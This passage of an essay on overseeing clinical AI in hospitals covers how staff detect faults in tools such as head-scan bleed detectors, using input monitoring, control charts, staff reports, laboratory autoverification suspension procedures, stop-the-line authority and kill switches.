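A hospital that monitors software by tracking a single number can miss faults that the number doesn't measure. For the head-scan software, the obvious number is the share of bleeds it fails to flag, because the committee approved the tool based on that figure. Staff who checked it weekly would have noticed the problem with the scanner update, but not the fault that drops a patient from the list when two scans arrive at the same instant. They calculate the miss rate only from scans on the list, so it excludes the dropped patient.

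To choose a metric in advance, somebody has to imagine a way for the process to fail and then find a measure of it. The metric will detect a different fault only if that fault happens to change the same number.

An average can hide even an expected failure. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, one generation of devices or one group of patients. Something similar happened at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, with a program that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the program's monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024 while the running average stayed below 5%. Many of the failures came from a new type of scanner.

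A metric can also make a good tool look bad. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and staff treat the patient in time to prevent this, the prediction counts as a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes research showing that such feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse. Retraining the model on those results could damage it.

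Other signals respond to many different faults, so the hospital doesn't have to predict which one will occur. Each signal misses some faults, and some signals arrive weeks late.

### Changes in what goes in and what comes out

The simplest way to notice a fault that nobody predicted is to count how often each program runs. Mayo's radiology department runs 17 AI programs that it built itself, which together process more than 10,000 sets of images a week. A weekly email tells the team how often each one ran. One week the count for a program that maps nerve fibres in the brain had dropped to zero because technologists had changed the description attached to the images, and the routing software no longer recognised them. The count for a second program, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, fell to zero after changes to the computer systems around it. Cook and colleagues note that before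 the department began systematic monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

Smaller changes are much harder to see. A larger hospital than the one described so far might scan 200 heads a day and find 10 bleeds. Its software normally misses 5% of them, and a milder fault raises this to 15%, so one extra patient a day waits in the ordinary queue. The software also flags ten healthy scans a day by mistake, so the fault lowers the average number of daily flags from 19.5 to 18.5. Chance alone moves the daily total by four or five, so a chart of flags might take months to reveal the fault.

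A change in a tool's inputs can give an earlier warning than any of the other signals. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals record the characteristics of incoming images when they accept a tool, then watch for departures from that baseline. Mayo's system sends an alert when a new scanner model appears in the data. An alert linked to the scanner's software version would have come on the day of the update, before any patient with a bleed had waited.

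But a change in the inputs does not show that anything is wrong. In one study that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, a model's measured performance stayed stable although the clinical setting changed. A hospital that stopped a tool at every new scanner setting would hardly ever use it, so it does better to respond to an input alert by checking the next few dozen cases. Input monitoring also misses anything that nobody records. If the department cuts its night shift from two radiologists to one, unflagged patients wait longer, but the images and flags look the same.

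Software can also check single cases. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, ran a group of other models alongside a bleed detector and used them to judge how far to trust each of its results. The method, which they tested on 2,919 scans, works without access to the commercial product's internals and without waiting for a radiologist's report. But models built in similar ways may all fail on images from the updated scanner and agree on a wrong answer.

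### What clinicians do with the output

When clinicians start rejecting a tool's output more often, something may have changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists override rates, alert volume and the time users take to respond among the things to monitor, but offers no data on how well these indicators work.

A flat override rate is harder to interpret than a rising one. If radiologists reject 5% of flags every month, the tool may be working well, or the radiologists may have stopped looking closely. Marcus Schabacker, head of the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, raised this problem at a conference in November 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports his example of a clinician who must look at an X-ray that AI has interpreted. A brief glance satisfies that requirement, so the hospital would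 have to audit its reviewers as well as the software to find out how often the reviewers catch a serious error.

Overrides also can't reveal a bleed that the software failed to flag, because the radiologist has no flag to reject. By contrast, a jump in false flags at the larger hospital would show up in the overrides within days, because radiologists would keep opening urgent scans and finding nothing.

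A change in users can look like a change in the tool. At Mayo, radiologists accept, reject or send back the results of some programs. The number of these responses once rose sharply for a program that measures body composition, because a single new user had been responding to the wrong program's results. The software was fine, but the team was right to investigate, and it improved its training material afterwards. Knowing the reasons for users' responses helps to tell such cases from faults in the software. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, on software that reads prostate biopsies, recommends recording whether pathologists changed the diagnosis after seeing the output and why they accepted or rejected it, although this takes extra typing.

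### Checking cases at random

Hospitals have long found errors by having a second person read a sample of cases. If software issues reports alone, there is no first human reading to compare with. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore proposes that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. Random checks are also feasible across many sites. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, examined a random sample of head scans from 44 British hospitals that used the same remote reading service. Some of the researchers worked for Qure.ai, which makes bleed-detection software.

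Random checks take a long time to reveal an increase in rare errors. Suppose the larger hospital re-reads 20 unflagged head scans a day. Before the fault, the sample would contain a missed bleed about once every 18 days, and afterwards about once every six. Weeks would pass before anyone could be confident that the rate had risen. In this case the hospital would do better to compare the bleeds that radiologists confirmed with the software's flags.

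A random sample is still useful because it isn't aimed at any particular error, but its value depends on where it comes from. An auditor who picks 20 entries from the reading list can't find a patient who dropped off that list, but could find them by picking 20 scans from the scanner's own log and following each to its final report. Comparing the two totals every night would be better still, since 200 scans in the log and 199 on the list would mean that a patient is missing from the list.

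### A control chart for missed bleeds

A hospital that checks confirmed bleeds needs a rule for telling whether errors come from a fault or from chance. Factories use statistical process control, a set of methods that define the normal range of variation and prompt a search for causes when results fall outside it. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) describes how the same approach can apply to clinical AI. One of its tools, the cumulative sum chart, is suited to detecting a small, lasting rise in errors.

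In the larger hospital, someone looks up each confirmed bleed and adds a score to a running total:

- If the software missed the bleed, the score is ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10.
- If the software found it, the score is ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11.

Each score compares how likely the result is at a 15% miss rate with how likely it is at 5%. A miss is three times as likely under the fault, so it scores 1.10, the natural logarithm of three. The total never falls below zero, so months of good results cannot hide a later problem. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 3. Starting from zero, three misses in five consecutive bleeds would trigger it, as would four in sixteen.

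While the software works normally, the total loses about 0.05 per bleed on average and keeps returning to zero. Under the fault it gains about 0.07. A standard approximation then gives the average number of checked bleeds before an alarm:

- after the fault begins: (3 + e⁻³ − 1) ÷ 0.0703 ≈ 29
- with no fault, so that the alarm is false: (e³ − 3 − 1) ÷ 0.0507 ≈ 317

Staff discover the fault after about three days if they check all ten bleeds a day, and after about 15 days if they check only two. Since the fault delays one extra patient a day, checking only two means that about 15 extra patients are delayed before discovery instead of about 3. The approximation ignores overshoot, because a miss usually carries the total past 3 instead of exactly to it. An exact calculation gives about 36 bleeds until a true alarm and about 520 between false ones, so the chart takes somewhat longer to detect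 the fault and raises somewhat fewer false alarms than the approximation suggests.

Lowering the threshold makes the chart more sensitive, but the hospital then has to investigate more false alarms. The table uses the same approximation and assumes that staff check all ten bleeds a day.

| Alarm threshold | Checked bleeds until the alarm | Extra patients delayed | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
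| 2 | 16 | about 2 | 9 days |
| 3 | 29 | about 3 | 32 days |
| 5 | 57 | about 6 | 9 months |

The choice between these rows can't be made on statistics alone. Choosing 2 over 5 means accepting a pointless investigation every nine days to spare about four patients a delay whenever such a fault occurs. The people responsible for the patients and for the staff's time should make that choice, with a statistician to explain the consequences of each setting. For the head-scan software, those people would be the head of radiology and whoever is responsible for clinical safety. The provider can advise, but it has a commercial interest in fewer alarms.

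They will find little outside guidance. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 earlier reviews, found that thresholds for action were only weakly standardised. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests separate warning and stop thresholds. The hospital could start looking for a cause when the total reaches 2 and reserve suspension for 5, which would make the frequent false alarms less disruptive.

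The chart would have worked well at the original, smaller hospital. The software there went from missing one bleed in twenty to missing eight in twenty, so the chart's total would have reached 3 after about eight bleeds, less than two days after the update. Nobody counted the late bleeds until day 20.

Like any metric chosen in advance, the chart can still miss other problems. It tracks missed bleeds, so it would stay flat if the software began flagging every second healthy scan. It also uses the radiologist's final report in place of the true diagnosis, which the radiology societies accept because nothing better is available day to day. If the radiologist also misses a bleed, perhaps because the software had not flagged it, the chart doesn't count it. The software's record may therefore look better as radiologists rely on it more.

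### Reports from staff and patients

People can report a problem that no one has created a category for. For example, nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts, although no one had set up a metric for a pandemic. People can report a fault within hours, but only if it is visible to them.

Even when staff report failures quickly, a hospital can take months to find the cause. When Mayo's artery program failed, imaging specialists had to outline the vessels by hand, which raised the median time for the job from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists often reported the failures, but each case looked different from the last, and the team could not find a cause. The team had every report it needed well before its annual review, but it found the pattern only at the review, when it compared all the failed runs and saw that very large images with thin slices were responsible.

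Somebody therefore has to read the reports together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs in real time from people who review results over days or weeks and can change the system. In its example, also about software that checks head scans for bleeding, a senior radiologist audits decisions and clinical safety officers watch for drift. This works only if the hospital gives these reviewers time and a way to hear from the radiologists on shift.

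Many problems go unreported. According to TechTarget, ECRI blames complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff do not feel safe raising concerns. The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed said that recording an AI error also makes more work for busy people. A button on the reading screen labelled "this looks wrong", with no further questions, might collect more reports than a detailed form, though the reports would be less informative.

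Patients were the first to know about the Therac-25 overdoses, but they rarely see the AI in a process like the head-scan list, so they can seldom report a fault in it. They can still report a four-hour wait, or a return to hospital with a worse headache. Whoever handles complaints would need to know which waits depend on software and pass those cases on. Some hospitals can search their records for patients who came back, without waiting for a complaint. El Arab and colleagues include a study that tracked repeat visits as part of its surveillance. This finds errors that everyone missed the first time, but only after the patient has become ill again.

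### Warnings from other hospitals

Some faults are too rare for one hospital to recognise. If a patient vanishes from the list once a year, staff will probably put it down to a clerical slip. Fifty hospitals with the same software would together see about one such case a week. When a Therac-25 radiotherapy machine injured a patient at Yakima, the staff did not know that other hospitals had reported similar injuries.

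On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that it was extending its Problem Reporting Network to errors involving AI. The network dates from 1972 and gives health workers a free, confidential way to report trouble with medical devices. It now explicitly accepts reports of incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour by AI tools, including errors caught before they reached a patient. ECRI says its clinical and engineering experts investigate every submission and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they issue a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators.

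Including near misses is important because the American reporting rules described earlier do not require a hospital to tell anyone about a malfunction that has injured nobody. But reporting to ECRI is voluntary, and reports do not show how often a tool fails, since nobody counts the times it worked. A hazard report also comes only after several hospitals have noticed the problem or one has investigated it well, so the first hospital to encounter a fault gets no warning from the others.

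By November the network had begun to receive AI reports, according to Health Data Management. Schabacker also said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use, and that it was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable.

Hospitals could also share monitoring results directly instead of waiting for incidents. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) studied such a service for Britain in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, but only in simulation, and several of them work for a company in the field. A shared service would especially help small hospitals. A hospital that finds two bleeds a week would need more than three months to check the 29 that the chart requires, while ten such hospitals together would need about ten days. The hospitals would have to use the same version of the software and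 similar scanners, or averaging their results would hide a fault at one of them.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI

The best figures on monitoring come from the American Hospital Association's information technology survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,562 general and acute care hospitals in 2023 and 2024. In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals that used machine learning in their record systems evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, and roughly another 20% did so for some or a few. About 18% did not know, which leaves very few that reported no monitoring.

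These numbers probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. The survey is voluntary, and hospitals that did not respond tended to be smaller, rural and outside large health systems. Huang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. The person who answers is usually the chief information officer, who may know that a policy exists without knowing whether anyone follows it. Both a yearly glance at a dashboard and a daily control chart could count as monitoring. The survey also covers models in the patient-record system, so it may be a poor guide to imaging software such as the head-scan tool. More worryingly, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year, and a hospital that does not know who made a model will struggle to get it repaired.

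The evidence from radiology is older and more limited. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Most of the radiologists' AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. Those who monitored their software usually compared its results with radiologists' reports by hand, some time afterwards, and few used automated or statistical methods. The interviewers had sought out people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may well monitor less. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

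Of the 124 respondents to ECRI's own survey, mostly people in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and about 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and ECRI does not present it as representative, but it is striking that so many people in these jobs could not say whether they had seen an error.

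Research gives hospitals few examples of monitoring to copy. In their review of reviews, El Arab and colleagues found that nearly everyone recommends monitoring after deployment, but few accounts describe mature monitoring in routine care. One of the included reviews examined 39 sources on monitoring, and only nine described methods that had been tested or used clinically. Another compared frameworks for introducing AI and found that 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. The 25 reviews draw partly on the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent reviews would be. Some hospitals may also monitor well without publishing anything about it.

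Manufacturers rarely plan for surveillance after deployment. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved AI products for health care included such a plan. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched its planned voluntary certification, which may change what American hospitals do. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that monitoring and validating safety performance is one of the certification's five areas.

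### A list of triggers

A signal is of little use if nobody has to respond to it, so the hospital needs triggers, which are signals that oblige it to act. Most triggers can be agreed before the process goes live. The paper on prostate biopsies suggests several, including a rise in missed cancers, repeated quality control failures, and a decline in performance after a change to the scanner, sample staining or the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends assessing any such change and retesting where necessary.

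These proposals mostly cover failures that people already expect. The list below adds triggers for failures they don't expect, with examples from the larger hospital. It is a starting point, since no study has tested such a list as a whole, and each hospital would have to set its own figures.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| A measure of harm crosses its threshold | The total on the control chart reaches 3 |
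| Output stops or jumps for no known reason | Twelve hours pass without a single flag |
| Something the process depends on changes | The scanner gets an update, or the night shift loses a radiologist |
| Two records disagree | The scanner's log shows 200 scans and the reading list 199 |
| Separate people report the same odd error | Two radiologists find unflagged bleeds in the same unusual place |
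| The process may have contributed to serious harm | A patient with an unflagged bleed dies while waiting |
| A warning comes from outside | ECRI, the provider or another hospital reports a fault in the same product |
| The monitoring stops | Nobody has updated the control chart for a week |
| Staff cannot explain what the process is doing | Scans from one ward keep moving to the bottom of the list, and neither the department nor the provider knows why |

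The response should depend on the trigger. A scanner update might require only a check of the next 30 bleeds, while a death could justify stopping the process the same hour. In every case, a named person should have to investigate by a set time and record the decision, even if it is to do nothing.

For the last trigger, staff should only have to explain how the process behaves. They should be able to say which version is running, which scans it receives, what it does with them and why its behaviour has changed. If the person responsible can't do this within, say, one working day, even with the provider's help, the hospital no longer understands the process well enough to know whom it might harm. The trigger should not depend on explaining fully how a neural network arrives at a particular result, because nobody can do that and the trigger would otherwise apply to such software every day.

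This trigger will sometimes interrupt a harmless process. The ward's scans might be at the bottom of the list because its doctors order mostly routine follow-ups, and the hospital might need two days to find that out. But the trigger doesn't depend on a measured decline, an injury or a known change, so it can catch a fault unlike any seen before. At Yakima, the staff wrote "cause unknown" in the record and kept using the machine. Under this trigger, the hospital would have had to decide whether to keep using it once the staff had recorded the cause as unknown.

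## Who may stop the process, and how is it stopped?

When a trigger obliges someone to act, that person needs permission and a practical way to stop the process. Clinical laboratories worked out both for their own software years before most hospitals bought any AI. Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, went further on permission in 2002, when it began to let any employee halt work that endangered a patient.

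### How laboratories suspend automatic release

A laboratory instrument measures something in a blood sample, such as potassium, and sends the result to a computer. If the result falls within limits the laboratory has set, the software releases it to the patient's record before anyone looks at it. Laboratories call this autoverification. Marquardt, Stang and colleagues (2019), in *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), consider it acceptable to release half of all results this way and think more than 95% may be possible.

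Suppose the software releases potassium results between 3.5 and 5.3 millimoles per litre, and the instrument starts to read 1.0 too low. A patient with a dangerous level of 6.2 gets a result of 5.2, which the software releases as normal. The doctor has no reason to question it. The same happens to every similar patient until somebody in the laboratory intervenes.

The College of American Pathologists requires the laboratories it accredits to have a procedure for rapidly suspending autoverification. Under the 2016 edition of its *Laboratory General Checklist*, staff should be able to suspend it if there is a problem with the test method, the instrument or the autoverification program, and they do not have to find the cause first.

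Some of the College's rules stop automatic release even if no one suspects a problem. Laboratories regularly test control samples, whose contents they know. Either the computer must check that recent control results were acceptable before it releases a result, or staff must disable autoverification after any unacceptable control result. If an instrument sends a warning that the program does not specifically recognise, the program must hold the result for a person to review. This last rule suits unforeseen risks well because nobody has to predict the warning. A head-scan tool built on the same principle would send every scan from an unfamiliar scanner version to a radiologist, so it would have stopped sorting those scans on the day of the update.

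Laboratories have applied such rules. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes a program that halts all automatic release if a control breaks a rule or 24 hours pass without a control result. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, the software sends any result that breaks a rule to a specialist and identifies the rule.

When a person has to do the stopping, the work takes several steps. FHS's *Autoverification Rapid Suspension Process* (2017), from a hospital group in Washington State, sets them out:

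1. The technician who finds the problem can suspend autoverification at the bench, and tells the manager as soon as possible.
2. The technician chooses how much to suspend, from a single test to everything that passes through a shared program.
3. Staff run samples to check that results no longer release themselves, and record this on a form.
4. Autoverification stays off until the department manager or laboratory director orders a restart. Staff then test it again.

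Test samples can show whether the software is still releasing results through a setting the technician overlooked. Kaiser Permanente's *Suspension of Autoverification for IRIS IQ200 and Remisol* has staff use a sample they already know is negative, filed under a number that belongs to no patient.

FHS had not always given technicians this authority. Under its *Autoverification Rapid Suspension Procedure* (2007), a department manager who wanted to suspend the software had to notify the computer support staff. FHS's undated *Auto verification policy* allowed only support staff to switch the software on or off. By 2017, FHS had changed its laboratory software, and the new program gave every technician a suspend button, which may explain why technicians gained the authority.

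These procedures have weaknesses that would matter most in an unforeseen failure. The FHS program requires the technician to choose one of four reasons for the suspension: the instrument, the test method, the autoverification program, or the middleware that connects instruments to the main system. A technician who cannot explain strange results must still pick one. Kaiser Permanente's policy is better because it also covers "any other situation" in which staff suspect the results. But when controls fail, it calls for suspension only after "thorough investigation and corrective action", so unsafe results could go out during the investigation unless the computer holds them. For one system, the instructions also require the technologist to use a computer in the manager's office, which may be locked at night.

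The FHS procedure lists one program by its initials, followed by two question marks and no instructions. A laboratory that practised suspending each system would find a gap like this before an emergency.

Suspending the software also means staff must do its checks. In 2021 the College began requiring laboratories to record their current autoverification rules in enough detail to use if the system fails (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021, *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update*). The extra work depends on the share of results the laboratory normally releases automatically. After a suspension, staff have twice as many results to review if that share is half, and twenty times as many if it is 95%.

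### Letting anyone stop the line

Virginia Mason took its approach from Toyota, whose assembly workers can stop the production line when they see a defect. *Safety Crusade*, a chapter of the book *Transforming Health Care*, describes how the hospital's leaders saw this on a visit to Japan and introduced "Patient Safety Alerts" at the hospital. Employees must immediately halt any activity that could cause a patient further harm, according to Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms*. After they report the problem, a patient safety specialist responds and starts an investigation if patients are at risk. The chief executive, Gary Kaplan, also had senior executives interrupt their work to answer alerts, to show that the hospital took them seriously.

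At first an alert had to concern something significant, and staff and executives argued for so long over what qualified that they delayed repairs. In February 2005 the hospital began to accept every safety concern and sort them into three colours. Red is for threats to life and other serious harm, and orange is for less severe problems, which often involve several departments. Yellow covers slips and hidden weaknesses, such as an out-of-date sandwich or a lift that keeps breaking down. About 1% of alerts were red, 8% orange and the rest yellow.

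The hospital had worried that it would stop too often. Cathie Furman, its quality executive, recalled the fear "that we would never get the line started again". Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* gives an average of 879 alerts, apparently per month, by the end of 2014. If 1% were still red, the hospital had a red alert every three or four days, which seems manageable. Staff could probably fix most of the others without interrupting care.

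How far the scheme made patients safer is much less certain. The institute, which promotes the hospital's methods, reports that professional liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015. It gives no comparison with other hospitals, where claims may also have fallen. Participation in the staff safety survey rose from 16% in 2004 to 88% in 2013. Even after eleven years of encouragement, only 80% of answers in 2013 indicated that staff speak up freely about threats to patients.

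The scheme also works best for things people do by hand. A nurse can refuse to start an infusion but cannot prevent software from sorting a list in another department. An alert about the head-scan software would bring a responder who might not know how to turn it off. Virginia Mason gives staff permission to stop a process, and a laboratory's suspend button lets them do it. Some hospitals may now have both. *Safety Crusade* predates Virginia Mason's merger with the group that wrote the laboratory procedure, and *Washington Health System Scores High in Safety and Quality* reports that the merged group was extending the alert scheme to all its hospitals.

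### Who should have the authority

A committee shouldn't be the only body able to stop a tool, although it can hear from every department that a decision affects, and Michigan's committee acted sensibly on the sepsis alerts. Suppose only a weekly committee could take the head-scan software off the list. The next meeting would be three and a half days away on average, and about six more patients would wait too long in the meantime.

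A duty officer, a named senior person on call at any hour, could decide within minutes and would have authority across departments, but someone has to call the officer first. The radiologists and technologists who use the list are likely to see trouble before anyone else, so there is a good case for letting them stop the software themselves and inform the officer afterwards.

If many people can stop the software, some will stop it for no good reason, but this should delay few patients. If 40 people have the authority and each makes one such mistake in ten years, the hospital will have four false stops a year. Suppose each lasts an hour, during which the radiologists can order the list only by the referring doctors' urgency. That order delays about 2.5 more patients a day than the software did when it worked properly, so the four stops together would delay fewer than one patient a year. Leaving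 the decision to a weekly committee would delay six in a single real failure, if the hospital had a second reader ready to search the unflagged scans. The result could be quite different for a tool that controls a drug pump, where even a brief stop can injure someone.

Far fewer people should be able to restart the software than to stop it. A mistaken restart exposes patients again while everyone believes the danger has passed, whereas colleagues can see and correct the disruption from a mistaken stop. In Tyler, the Therac-25 overdosed a second patient four days after the cancer centre resumed treatment. Kaiser Permanente allows only managers and lead technologists to re-enable one of its two systems. FHS requires a manager's or director's order to restart, but its newer software lets any technician press "Resume", with "Problem resolved" already entered as the reason. The restriction therefore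 depends on everyone knowing the rule.

This arrangement fails if nobody on call can restart the software. A false stop from 8 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday would delay about six patients, as many as the slow committee would.

Hospitals also need a rule for disagreements. At Virginia Mason, an executive who thought an event did not deserve an alert could not dismiss it alone. The question went to Furman, and to Kaplan if she was unsure. A hospital could apply this rule to automated processes, so that a manager whose department benefits from the software cannot overrule a stop without a second senior person's agreement.

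The authority to stop a process is of little use to staff who expect trouble for using it. *Safety Crusade* describes a nurse who was about to give chemotherapy when she noticed that the patient had not had two tests required by the protocol. The doctor told her to start anyway. She telephoned the chief of cancer services, who took her side, and the doctor then called her and verbally abused her. The hospital took him off duty while it investigated, and senior executives thanked her personally. In the institute's version, the nurse called the formal alerts herself, but both versions say that the incident persuaded other staff that the hospital would support them.

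But that nurse was right, so her case does not show how a hospital treats someone who stops a process and turns out to be wrong. Virginia Mason lets staff report their own mistakes without punishment, but that covers a different situation. For automated processes, the hospital could promise in writing to judge a stop by what the person knew at the time. If three late bleeds in a night turn out to be bad luck, the radiologist who stopped the software still acted correctly, and the record should reflect that. Managers would also need to explain what they found. Virginia Mason staff who did not report problems gave reasons including fear of being shunned by colleagues, the time it took, and earlier reports that had led to nothing.

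Recording every stop also shows the hospital where staff are working around a problem. Hospital staff interviewed for *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, a Romanian study, described their own informal rules for stopping. An intensive care nurse would stop and ask for confirmation whenever a label did not match a chart, or a patient did not match a wristband. These stops prevented errors, but the incidents never entered the reporting system. If radiologists work around the software without reporting it, the hospital cannot know that they have stopped trusting it.

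### Choosing how much to stop

The measures in the table form a graded response, from closer checking to suspension. A hospital does not always have to switch a process off completely.

| Measure | Failure it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check more cases | A weak or ambiguous signal, such as a new scanner version | Patients remain exposed while staff check |
| Hide the output | Advice that misleads the people who read it | No help with a tool that acts without anyone reading its output |
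| Restrict use to some patients or sites | A fault confined to one scanner or one group of patients | The hospital must know whom the fault affects |
| Return to an earlier version | A fault that began with an update | The old version may be unavailable or have faults of its own |
| Require approval of each action | Wrong actions that a person can recognise in time | Too slow when there are many actions |
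| Suspend | Serious harm, or a fault that nobody can explain or confine | Staff need another way to do the work |

Hiding the output of an advisory tool is useful because the software can keep running in the background. If an application starts to classify too many skin lesions as benign, the hospital can remove its results from doctors' screens and still compare them with later biopsies, so that staff learn how serious the fault is without exposing patients to it.

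Requiring approval would suit a program that adjusts insulin doses, if a nurse can see both the proposed dose and the patient's blood sugar, because an absurd dose would stand out. It would not suit the head-scan list, because nobody can approve a scan's position without reading the scan. Even with insulin, a nurse who has approved two hundred sensible doses may not look closely at the next one, so approval works better for days than for months.

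To restrict use or return to an earlier version, the hospital needs to know something about the cause. In the head-scan case, it could let the software sort only the images from the second scanner, which has not been updated. It could also ask the manufacturer to reverse the update on the emergency scanner. Reinstalling an earlier version of the head-scan software would not help, because that software has not changed.

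When nobody knows whom a fault might harm, it is safer to start with the strongest measure that the hospital can carry out without causing greater harm, and relax it as staff learn more. Starting with the mildest measure can be disastrous if the fault is serious and unexplained. After the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, the manufacturer relied on visual checks and a repair based on a guess, and four more patients received overdoses. When the possible harm is small or staff understand the fault, the hospital can reasonably start with the mildest measure and go further only if it fails.

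### Why an acting tool needs a safe state

When staff switch off a tool that only gives advice, they lose the advice but keep making the decisions. A tool that carries out tasks itself may be partway through one when it is stopped, and patients may depend on that task continuing, so the hospital has to decide in advance what state the process should be left in.

The safe state differs by process. When a laboratory suspends autoverification, the instruments keep measuring, but staff must review the results before release. This is safe if they review urgent results quickly. Stopping a drug pump, however, could kill a patient who needs a continuous infusion. A safer design might return to the last rate a clinician set, sound an alarm and accept no further changes from the software.

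Staff need to know which control stops the automatic step and leaves the rest of the service running, because the most powerful control is not necessarily the safest. The FHS procedure includes the emergency stop button on the analyser, which stops all processing, including the tests. Another option stops everything that goes through the middleware. Either would prevent the release of wrong results, but the hospital might also have to wait for correct ones.

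The head-scan list is in a safe state when every scan is still on it, in order of arrival, and the screen clearly shows that the software has stopped sorting. Without that notice, radiologists could take the absence of flags to mean that nobody on the list had a suspected bleed. The hospital should also compare the list with the scanner's log, in case a patient is missing.

### What gets in the way

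Many hospitals would find it hard to do any of this, because they do not know exactly which tools they have. The white paper *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, Duke University, 2026) draws on a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators. It concludes that clear accountability for individual tools is "often lacking in practice", and recommends a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the organisation, with its purpose, intended users, conditions for use and the person accountable for it. Dennstädt and colleagues also list an inventory among the things European hospitals must have.

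In an inventory for emergencies, the entry for the head-scan software would also need to show how to stop it, who can do so at night, and which scanner version it depends on. The inventory should cover software that follows fixed rules as well as AI.

Joyce and colleagues want each tool to have two owners, one who understands the clinical work and one who understands the technology. A hospital that buys a tool still needs its own technology owner, and some health systems give the role to a member of the IT staff. A separate team should oversee the owners, and if possible no owner should sit on it. When an owner changes jobs, somebody has to reassign the responsibility so that the duty officer can find the current owner's name.

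Before a tool goes live, its team should plan how to pause or disable it and what staff will do instead, so that taking it offline does not disrupt care. The team should also prepare milder measures, such as secondary checks, temporary restrictions and changes to the settings. This advice is sound but rests on expert opinion. No one has yet shown that hospitals stop failing tools sooner when they assign each tool an owner and keep an inventory of their tools.

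Some health systems have begun to adopt such measures. Duke Health assigns every AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner, and has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When a report is flagged, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI team join the usual investigation, and the owners carry out the remedy. Bryan Health, described in the same white paper, puts proposed tools through up to five reviews (clinical, IT and security, legal, quality, and data), each with 12 questions. It was still preparing its criteria for overseeing tools after they go live. Both descriptions give much more detail about approving and investigating tools than about stopping one at night.

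Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health IT leaders now design a tool's kill switch before launching the tool. This is encouraging, but a few leaders' accounts cannot show how common the practice is or whether the switches work.

A switch may exist but be hard to find, particularly if the tool is one function inside a large patient-record system. In the FHS laboratory software, one way to disable autoverification requires supervisory access and a search through several menus. Another is a button that any technician can reach from an everyday screen. Only the button is much use to a technician working alone at night. The worst case is a function that nobody can switch off separately, because few people would shut down a whole record system to stop one bad alert.

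Suppliers can make matters worse by changing software without the hospital's involvement. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to require suppliers to point out any version change that may affect patient safety. Laboratories have a stronger tradition of local control. CLSI's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006) makes the laboratory director responsible for choosing the rules, and calls for software that lets the laboratory change them quickly and easily. Marquardt and colleagues warn that ready-made rule sets from a supplier can be dangerous if they do not fit the local instruments and patients.

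A hospital that buys a finished AI product will seldom have that much control, so it has to get what it can from the contract. Dennstädt and colleagues argue that hospitals should move from one-off purchases to a partnership with the supplier for as long as the tool is in use. A partnership would be a poor bargain if the hospital needed its partner's consent to stop. For a tool like the head-scan software, a hospital could ask for the right to:

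- switch it off at any time, without the supplier's agreement or a financial penalty
- switch off one function while the rest of the product keeps running
- receive notice of updates, and postpone or reverse them
- reach someone at any hour who can stop software that runs on the supplier's own computers
- keep the logs and a record of the version that was running when the fault appeared

A small hospital may have too little bargaining power to get all of this from a large supplier. If so, it should at least make sure that its own staff can disconnect the software from the list.

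### From alarm to safe state

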